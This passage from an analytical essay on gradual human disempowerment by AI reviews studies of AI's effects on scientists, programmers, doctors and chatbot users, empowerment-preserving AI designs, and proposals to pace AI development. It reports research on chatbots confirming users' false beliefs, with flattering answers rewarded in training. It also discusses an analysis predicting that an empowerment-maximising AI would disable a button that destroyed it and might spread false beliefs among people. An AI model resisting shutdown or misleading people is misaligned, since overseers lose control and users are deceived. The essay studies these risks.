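Kulveit answered that property also depends on the state to enforce it. The essay's author asked why that would matter more than it does today, since ownership already depends on the state. Another commenter gave a good reason: a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody can earn a living by working, everybody is in the pensioner's position.

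Ownership is still worth having, because a million shareholders with lawyers and votes would be harder to rob than a million people who relied on an annual payment. But shares would work best as a replacement for wages if people received them while their work still gave them bargaining power.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, asks how a society would let this process run to the end. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe many ways a loss could grow but hardly any ways people could stop it. He says they treat people as "relatively static onlookers."

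Jedlička expects resistance to AI to begin with what people believe. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. People may also resist a machine simply because they feel it is taking away their freedom. Others will defend AI because they rely on it for work or companionship, so Jedlička thinks open conflict is more likely than a smooth decline in human influence.

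He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. Europe has strong protections for workers, China's ruling party controls both companies and public debate, and the United States leaves much more to the market. Early choices can also last. Britain settled a dispute between rival railway gauges by law in 1846, and decisions about who controls AI models could be as hard to reverse.

Jedlička's term *social singularity* means the point at which expectations of very powerful AI change politics enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. If that happens, predicting that people will lose influence could help prevent that loss.

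This is a good objection to any claim that people will become irrelevant without resisting, but a weaker one to the claim that they will lose. The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines, and Jedlička himself notes that a government that crushes a revolt can end up stronger. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance will lose its force as people become less necessary, which could happen even if people resist a great deal. In the tax example, a revolt by a fifth of workers would succeed early on and fail completely later.

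Differences between countries could also help, since a country that kept people in charge would give others an example to follow. But that country might grow more slowly, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies would then be those whose people had the least influence.

### Noticing in time

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can mostly leave this problem until later. A gradual loss of influence would give people time to study it and ask AI for help, whereas a coup might be over before anyone could respond. Only a few companies and countries lead in AI, which should also make it easier for them to agree on limits.

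Each step in a gradual loss of human influence may look like a sensible saving. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, without any malice. If the share of a ministry's decisions that people make falls by 5% a year, no single year's drop will cause alarm, but after thirty years the share will be only about a fifth of what it was. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice such small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

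The losses would also be hard to judge without a clear baseline. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on how well societies serve people now, which may be difficult to measure correctly. If voters already have much less influence than they think, they may have less to lose, but they are also less able to protect the influence they have.

Waiting is reasonable if change is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But a loss of influence could be gradual, in the sense that it involves no sudden seizure of power, and still happen quickly. If it took five years, most democracies would have only one or two elections in which to respond.

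Even leaders who saw the danger might not agree on what to do. One commenter on the essay noted that people who cooperate must still bargain over how to divide the gains, and often no division is obviously fair. Two countries might both want to slow down but never agree on which should stop first.

### An AI adviser for everyone

Perhaps AI could protect people's influence as well as erode it. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, people could understand complicated laws, spot misleading advertisements and learn which politicians had voted against their interests. Kulveit and colleagues list such AI delegates among the ideas worth developing. Companies would have to compete for customers, and it seems unlikely that AI systems in rival firms and countries would all conspire against people.

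Competition between users could cause people to lose influence even if AI systems never conspire. An investor who insists on understanding every trade may earn less than one who lets her AI adviser act alone, so in time most investors might stop asking for explanations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a similar danger in the workplace, where teams of people and AI might outperform people working alone but produce results that fit human values less well.

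Helping one person can also hurt another. In the simple grid worlds simulated in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that helped its user reduced a bystander's power in 27% to 96% of cases, depending partly on the goal its designers gave it. These simulations are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real life, but an AI that loyally advises a landlord could reduce a tenant's power in the same way.

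Much depends on whether better advice makes it easier for people to act together. In the earlier example of two AI companies, even a brilliant adviser would have told either company to release early until the two had an agreement that made testing worthwhile. Good advisers might draft that agreement faster than any human lawyer, and Drexler's inspection tools might help enforce it. But the companies had something to offer each other. A tenant's adviser could draft an equally good agreement with her landlord or her government, but they might no longer need anything from her except her vote, if elections still counted.

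## What have present AI systems done to people's options?

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI systems, and researchers have begun to measure the effects on scientists, programmers, doctors and people who ask chatbots for advice. These studies record what people did, such as publishing a paper or finding a growth in a patient's bowel. People's options also include things they could have done but didn't, which leave no record, so any conclusion about how AI changed those options is partly inferred.

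### Three times the papers

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify from a paper's title and abstract whether the scientists had used AI. It identified about 311,000 such papers (0.75%), and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts.

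Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and their work received nearly five times as many citations. They also led their first research project sooner, after an expected 7.3 years instead of 8.7. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, so ambitious scientists being quicker to pick up new tools probably doesn't explain all of it. The researchers accept, however, that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

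Even if AI caused the whole difference, some AI users may have become leaders in place of other scientists. Among junior scientists who used AI, 45% went on to lead a project, compared with about 40% of the others. Suppose a field has 1,000 junior scientists and half of them use AI. At those rates, 225 of the AI users and 198 of the others become leaders, or 423 in all. If everybody then takes up AI and the field still has room for only 423 leaders, each junior scientist's chance is about 42%, lower than the early users' 45%. The field might grow if AI led to more discoveries, but comparing users with non-users can't show whether it would.

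### A smaller patch of science

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew batches of AI papers and batches of other papers, found the centre of each batch, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖, where c is the average of all the points pᵢ.

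They call this distance the batch's *knowledge extent*. Its median was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers also clustered more tightly around a few problems. Scientists' use of AI on a topic was almost unrelated to its popularity or funding, but it was related to the amount of available data. Questions about how natural phenomena began often have little data, so scientists who rely on AI have less reason to choose them.

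According to the paper's summary, AI shrinks the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63%. The measurement doesn't establish this, because it compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. AI papers narrow science as a whole only if scientists abandon other topics to write them, and they make up just 0.75% of all papers, so they can't yet have narrowed it very much. Some of the difference may also come from the wording of the abstracts. Papers that mention neural networks share some vocabulary whatever their subject, which could bring their points closer together. A comparison with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy, would show how much this matters.

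There is better evidence that scientists who build on AI papers pay less attention to each other. Two papers that cite the same AI paper are 22% less likely to cite one another than two that cite the same non-AI paper. Across all the papers in the study, some pairs that didn't cite each other were extremely close in subject, so two teams can do nearly the same work without knowing it.

These figures measure individual success and the topics scientists chose collectively. They don't directly measure anyone's options. A biologist is still free to study a question with little data, but she may have to compete for a job against people who publish three times as much. If she can't get one, she has lost the option in practice. The study doesn't test whether this happens.

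Most of the AI in the study is also older than ChatGPT. Scientists used it mainly to find patterns in large datasets, so they favored subjects that had them. A language model that suggests hypotheses might lead them to a wider range of subjects. Hao and colleagues found the same results in the available papers from the language-model era, but they call that analysis preliminary.

### Fewer beginners

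Teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, 31% fewer than the 2.89 on other teams, but only 11% fewer established scientists. This matters outside science too, because most skilled workers learn by doing the simpler parts of a job beside somebody experienced.

Teams that use AI may be smaller because AI now does the work that teams used to give to beginners. Or projects that suit AI may always have needed fewer people, because much of the work happens on a computer instead of at a laboratory bench. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by following the same laboratories before and after they took up AI. If a field gained 45% more teams as a result of teams becoming smaller, it would employ as many junior scientists as before. The figures suggest that beginners who get a place and use AI are less likely to leave research. Whether young people as a whole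 have more options depends on how many get a place, which average team size doesn't measure.

### Eight times the code

Software is a good field for studying AI's effect on production because programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store code and work on it together. They used data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, to see when each programmer started using an AI tool.

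People often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, which can make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similar programmer who was also active in the same week a year earlier. They repeated the comparison with Docker, a popular non-AI tool that packages programs so they run on any computer. After adopting Docker, programmers made about 23% more *commits* (saved sets of changes to a project). After adopting AI agents that work alongside them, they made 109% more, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of that increase.

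The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after a programmer started using each kind of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types.

| Stage of the work | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Changes submitted for review | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
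| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Programmers using an agent changed more than eight times as much code but released only a fifth more software. With autonomous agents included, the three kinds of tool together increased commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

Some of the extra code is probably padding, since AI agents tend to write at length, but that can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits. Demirer and colleagues blame bottlenecks. Somebody still has to check the changes, fit them together and decide that the program is ready. In their model, each stage combines what comes from the stage before with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. With the values they fitted to the autocomplete results, and with human effort unchanged, a standard version of the model is

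y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where x is the output of one stage and y the output of the next, both as multiples of their level before AI. Autocomplete raised x to 3.28 for lines of code, which gives y = 1.54 for files, close to the 51% increase in the table. Applying the formula to each later stage in turn gives a rise in releases of about 9%. If x were infinite, so that code cost nothing at all, the rise in releases would still be about 9%. Agents did better than this limit because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review.

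The model is very simple, and the figure for releases is less reliable than the others. Nearly all of the 20% increase comes from programmers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's agent. Their releases rose by 29%, while the increase for the agents from GitHub and OpenAI was close to zero. Claude Code may be better at helping people finish things, or it may attract programmers who were going to finish more anyway. The data on individual programmers end in December 2025. Claude Code's effect had grown sharply after Anthropic released a better model that autumn, so the gap between code and releases may have narrowed since.

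### Apps that nobody downloads

If AI lets programmers release more software, the public has more programs to choose from. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose sharply from the middle of 2025 on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of these four large marketplaces, and a growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have found them yet.

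Under Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, each of these apps would add to people's freedom, even a to-do list much like dozens of others. Download figures are a useful correction, but they miss software that people write for themselves. Morozov built a language-learning app in an afternoon, and it had one user. It gave him something he couldn't have had before, but these measures don't count it because it never needed a marketplace. Marketplace data is therefore fair evidence that AI has not yet enriched the supply of popular software, but poor evidence of what individuals can now make.

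Simple comparisons over time can also overstate AI's effect. Packages for the programming language Python that began in 2014 had about 6 releases in their first year, and those that began after ChatGPT appeared had about 13. But according to *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), the number had already reached 10 by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed. More than half of the increase must therefore have another cause, such as software that automates testing and release.

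Creative work seems to have followed a similar course. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Readers who can still find the good books need not be worse off, and a few of the additional books may be excellent, but having to search through three times as many books to find a good one would harm them. Other researchers found that a similar increase in new work on a marketplace for stock images crowded out some existing sellers, who lost some of their income. Neither result shows whether the new work is more alike, and three times as many books could contain less variety than before.

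### When the AI is switched off

A tool can also change what its users can do without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The system was active only on some days, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before an AI system was introduced with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of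 patients were equally healthy, then for every 1,000 patients examined, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 in whom they would previously have found them.

With the system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before it was installed. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it.

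But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but for more than a third of patients they did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. And the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

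Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the marks and paid less attention when there weren't any. If so, they could recover by concentrating harder, and the loss would not be lasting, though it would still have affected the patients they saw in those months.

A longer study in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one hospital for three years after a similar system was installed in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, matched for their characteristics. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept up their high detection rates, and the weaker ones showed no clear change. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term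 learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal."

Both results might be right if doctors rely on a new system for a few months and then learn to work well with and without it. A change in the patients could also explain the Polish drop on its own. Together, the studies make lasting harm to experienced doctors look less likely, but evidence from a single hospital can't rule it out. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work first with AI and then without it, or the reverse, would be much more convincing.

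The Japanese study also left out examinations by novices, and all the Polish doctors were experienced, so neither study shows what happens to doctors who train with the marks always on the screen and never learn to do without them. That matters for hospitals' options as well as the doctors' own. A hospital whose doctors can't work unaided isn't free to drop a system that breaks down or becomes too expensive, and has to accept whatever the supplier offers.

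### "Give me the script"

People can also keep all their skills but use them to act on beliefs or wishes that aren't really their own. *Who's in Charge?* looks for this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't truly reflect her values, or her actions don't align with those values.

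Suppose a woman has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might falsely convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into agreeing that jobs should come before wildlife, which she didn't think before. Or she might judge everything correctly but ask it to write her public comment, and send one that doesn't express her view. In each case she has the same vote and the same right to comment, but she is less likely to bring about the result she wants. Losing a skill doesn't by itself have this effect. Someone who can no longer steer by the stars can still get where she wants to go with satellite navigation.

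The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model discarded conversations that had little to do with the question, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Transcripts rarely show what people really value or what they did afterwards, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for harm.

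About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In some conversations, the chatbot answered people who believed they were under surveillance with words such as "CONFIRMED." In others, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and appeared to use them word for word. A few later said they regretted it.

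The share of conversations with signs that harm had actually followed was 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell the chatbot. Errors by the rating model could make the estimates of severe potential too high. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's, but the scale has only four levels. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 500 of the 760 conversations it flagged per million for distorted beliefs would be false cases. The rates are therefore rough, though the differences between subjects are too large to dismiss on these grounds. Even a rate of one in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe potential a day for a service that handled 100 million.

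Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Companies that train their chatbots on users' ratings may therefore be rewarding behaviour that users will later regret. The researchers also tested an AI model that scores possible answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored more disempowering answers above less disempowering ones.

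A more innocent explanation is that people often want to defer to somebody, as a patient may when she lets her doctor choose a treatment. But users usually approve of a message before they have seen the results of sending it, so asking them again a month later would be a better test. Sen's warning about people who learn to want less also applies, since a person who has adopted a chatbot's judgment may be perfectly satisfied with it.

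Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust the chatbot with more personal questions.

### From autocomplete to superintelligence

Far more capable AI could increase software releases by much more than the modest rise seen so far. Releases lagged because people still had to do the later stages of the work, and a superintelligence could, by definition, do nearly all of them. In the model above, eight times as much code has little effect while human effort stays the same, but if AI could also triple what goes into each later stage, releases would triple. But the model includes only the making of software, and people who already have more apps than they use would have no more hours in the day to use new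 ones.

Effects that depend on people's behaviour may carry over better to superintelligence. A scientist whose career benefits from AI has a reason to use it even if it draws everyone towards the same problems, and a more capable system would strengthen that reason. People would probably still like advice that flatters them. But a more capable adviser could be better at flattery or better at noticing when its user is about to do something she will regret, depending on what its developers reward. Present studies can therefore identify some of the pressures that superintelligence would affect, but not how large the effects would be or, in some cases, their direction.

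None of these studies looked for AI systems that seek power, so they are not evidence for or against the danger of a takeover. They also provide only limited evidence about the gradual loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens once institutions no longer need people, but every institution in these studies still needed them. The Polish centres, for example, could switch off their AI system and keep working, though they might find somewhat fewer adenomas than they did before adopting it.

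## Can AI be designed and paced so that people's options stay open?

Some chatbot users regretted sending messages they had asked the chatbot to write. An AI system can do exactly what people ask and still leave them with less control over their lives. Several researchers have therefore tried to design systems that keep people's options open. Others, including the heads of two leading AI companies, want to slow development so that people have time to decide what to build.

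### Perfect advice

Efforts to make AI follow human intentions usually treat those intentions as fixed. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this overlooks where intentions come from. People's aims depend partly on their surroundings, which include any AI adviser they use. Someone whose adviser keeps recommending whatever is easiest to get may come to want that and little else. She would still feel in control, because she can feel that she chose something without knowing what made her want it.

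In their simulation, a person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run, though the value of each drifts at random. An AI that knows the person's values perfectly recommends whichever action is currently best, and its advice slightly raises that action's value. This effect is only 1/200 as strong as the random drift. Within 10,000 steps, nearly all the person's reward comes from one of the four actions. The total reward is also much larger than without the AI, so a satisfaction survey would show an improvement.

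Such weak pushes can matter because pushes in the same direction add up, while random changes mostly cancel out. For example, 10,000 random changes of size 1 typically produce a total shift of about 100, while 10,000 pushes of size 1/200 produce a shift of 50. After 40,000 steps, both shifts are about 200.

The simulation assumes that advice changes what people value, so it can't show how often advice has that effect. Losing three actions that are no more rewarding than the fourth may also matter little, at least while the fourth remains rewarding.

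Mitelut and his colleagues propose that AI systems score human agency separately from reward. A system would track the goals each affected person could still pursue and be penalized for any action that removed one. A large enough penalty would outweigh any reward. A reader objected that wanting to choose is itself a human value, so an AI that learned people's values would protect their choices anyway. The reply was that a system balancing many values will keep trading some away, and that human values are flexible enough to allow this. This is a good reply if AI influences the values it is learning, because people who had stopped wanting choices would no longer teach it to protect those choices.

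More worryingly, Mitelut and colleagues want to remove as much live human feedback as possible from safety evaluations, because a superhuman system could deceive human judges. AI systems would instead judge their own effects on people. People would lose their say over which options the system protects, and if its list of goals left out something important, they would have no reliable way to correct it.

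### Stopping before the decision

Another approach leaves people to make the decisions and trains the AI to help them get there. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried this with assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. An ordinary assistant may guess what she wants and write a long block of code, which she accepts and then has to search for the one wrong assumption. Their method trains an assistant to stop earlier:

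1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate how likely the text after the cut is, given only the text before it.
3. Find the longest continuation whose probability stays above a chosen threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 80%, and the next four words have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 40%. The first three together have a probability of about 90%, but adding the fourth lowers it to about 36%, so the assistant learns to write the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

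The connection with *empowerment*, the measure of how much a person's actions can determine what happens later, comes from the inequality

I(A; S) ≤ H(A),

where A is the programmer's next piece of text and S is the future program. If A is easy to predict, its uncertainty H(A) is low, so it can carry little information about S. The assistant takes over this low-empowerment typing, and the programmer reaches her next real decision sooner. Nobody has to tell the assistant what she is trying to make.

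Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming problems and evaluated them on 554 others. In the evaluation, a language model stood in for the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding some code of its own. With Google's Gemma 3 as the programmer and a small Llama model as the assistant, 17.6% of the programs passed every test, compared with 7.0% for the best baseline.

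The paper's summary reports an average gain of 192% over an assistant trained only to imitate code. But when a larger Llama model played the programmer, one such assistant did worse (9.7%) than an untrained one (17.0%). The new method's 28.2% was about two thirds higher than the untrained assistant's result. With one of the other assistants, the gain over the best baseline was two percentage points, which could be chance. None of the baselines was a programmer working alone, so these tests don't show whether any of the assistants was better than having no assistant.

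Eighteen people then tried two assistants on a Python problem without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the empowerment assistant than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of the empowerment assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. But it made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, so people accepted roughly 17 from it and 21 from the other. They seem to have liked it partly because it interrupted them less. Its threshold was only about 6%, much looser than the 80% in the simulations, so the two sets of results come from rather different assistants.

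A predictable decision can still be important. If most programmers store passwords in the same unsafe way, the assistant will fill in the unsafe code without pausing, yet it may stop to let the user name a variable. The method preserves people's control over unusual decisions, which comes close to Alexander's condition that users decide about their own places. But it can cause them to miss the chance to reject a common mistake.

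### Everybody's last choice

An AI assistant that empowers its user may disempower other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until her colleagues struggle to meet. The assistant can do this without knowing that the colleagues exist. In the paper's simulations, more capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the harm depended heavily on the objective their designers had chosen. A better objective might therefore prevent much of the harm.

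Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that counts everyone. For each person, the machine calculates Heitzig's goal-based measure without the logarithm, so someone who can certainly reach any of four goals has a score, X, of 4. The machine then tries to keep the sum

1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + 1/X₃ + …

as small as possible, with one term for each person. The full version also takes account of later times and discourages large swings in people's power.

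Suppose two people have two options each, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the machine takes an option from the first person, her term rises to 1. The total is then above 1 even if the second person has a million options, so giving him more can't make up for leaving her with only one.

This protection is guaranteed only if a single other person gains options. Three people with two options each give a sum of 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. If the machine leaves one person with one option and gives the others five each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so the machine would choose the new arrangement.

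A follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), shows how to strengthen the protection by changing each term to 1/X^ξ. Gains to k others who also start with two options then can't outweigh the loss of one person's last choice, as long as k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against a million others requires a ξ of about 20. At that setting, the term for a person with two options is about a million times as large as the term for a person with four, so the machine would give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the fewest options.

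The 2025 paper includes one small experiment, with a robot, a simulated person and a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging evidence that a machine can be useful without guessing anyone's goal. But an experiment with only one person can't test the rule about inequality, and the 2026 paper adds proofs but no new experiment.

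### The off switch

The same mathematics predicts that if people give the wrong order 10% of the time, such a machine would ask them to confirm each order once and start again if the two answers disagreed. In Heitzig and Potham's example, this lowers the chance of carrying out the wrong order from 10% to about 1.2%. Asking more often would waste time and give people more chances to make a mistake.

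An AI designed to keep people's options open would usually let them pause it. But it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose whatever its help enabled them to do. The more they depended on it, the stronger its reason to disable even the pause button. A hospital would therefore have the most trouble switching off a system its doctors could no longer work without, which is also the system it would most need to be free to replace. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will one day act at random or against people, which would give it a reason to keep them capable of managing without it. Nobody has shown that this would work in a real system.

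The machine would also offer shorter menus to people who make more mistakes. In one model with typical settings, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. That is about 19 options when β is 3 and six when β is 2. A shorter menu might be less confusing, but she wouldn't know which options the machine had left out, or that it had shortened her menu because it estimated that she makes more mistakes.

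A measure based on goals doesn't count a person as powerful for having hundreds of useless switches. But errors in the machine's model of the world can still make the measure too high. For example, a machine that assumed every tenant could understand a forty-page contract would calculate that writing one had given tenants many rights. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the machine might sometimes mislead people about each other. If villagers would pay for a shared well only when they believed their neighbours were paying, the machine could increase everyone's power by spreading that belief, even if it was false.

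### Do chatbots leave decisions to people?

Some behaviours that support people's agency are easy to look for in ordinary chatbots. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six such behaviours, with 500 questions per behaviour. One AI model wrote and filtered the questions, and another marked the answers by deducting points for specific faults.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
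|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an odd personal value ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a longer passage | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Wants guidance but not the answer | 33.5% |
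| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Newer models did better on some behaviours and worse on others. The newest models in the study scored between 62% and 81% on asking questions, while twelve older ones scored below 10%. But on social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% and its Claude 4 models only 12% to 24%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. Companies can evidently train most of these behaviours into models, but can also lose them while improving something else.

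As a check, 468 people marked 900 of the answers. The AI marker agreed with their average more closely than individual people did, though only moderately. Deciding what deserves a high mark is harder. In the test of value manipulation, a user might prefer the worse-paid of two jobs because of a palindrome, and a model loses points if it steers her towards the better-paid one, though a good friend might at least mention the difference in pay.

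The test of important decisions shows how a system can withhold help to keep choices open. A simulated user asks the model for a decision and gives a reason for wanting one, such as stress, and the model scores well if it declines. Suppose an exhausted woman has to choose a nursing home for her father by tomorrow. A list of things to consider would leave the decision with her, but she may already know everything on it. A recommendation with reasons, which she could reject, would probably help her more. The typical model expressed hesitation and then recommended something anyway, which may be better advice than its score suggests.

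Sturgeon and colleagues recognise that some people will prefer assistants with lower scores, and they warn developers against training models to maximise the scores. Their tests cover only single exchanges in English. The newest models they tested were GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the scores are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

### Buying time

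A company may ignore these designs if a less careful product sells better. Slowing the whole industry would reduce that pressure and give people time to test the alternatives. A society that waits can still build superintelligence later, while one that builds it and loses control may never get another chance. Waiting also takes options away, most obviously from patients who die before AI finds a cure.

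In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A month later, there was still no formal agreement to slow down, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). But the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up.

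His own company was speeding up instead, as METR found during its weeks there. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, announcing that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company wanted to address safety and security concerns before starting.

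The delay is at least six weeks long, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using it. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving model capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay. These steps should make theft and misuse less likely, but they don't give anyone outside the company more influence over what it builds.

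### A control rod

Amodei thinks voluntary steps are not enough and proposes five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could block a dangerous release. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the other two principles as a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors and a slower pace of frontier AI development generally.

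The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days with its most advanced new models, except for safety research, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

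Even a short wait before each new model helps build the next could matter. Suppose the first new model takes 180 days to build, and each model halves the time needed for the next. The build times of 180, 90, 45 days and so on never add up to more than 360 days, so there would be no limit to the number of generations in a year. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping with the next, no more than about four generations that build on each other could fit in a year, however fast the models work. Older models could keep doing research during the wait, so the rule would slow the feedback between generations much more than the research itself.

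OpenAI has suggested other limits. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November it published its models' *perplexity* and proposed using this measure to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Companies could agree on how fast perplexity may fall, but later training or better tools can also make a model more capable, and these might hardly change its perplexity. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. That gap in intelligence is closer to what people fear than perplexity is, but it is much harder to measure.

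### Who gains from a slowdown?

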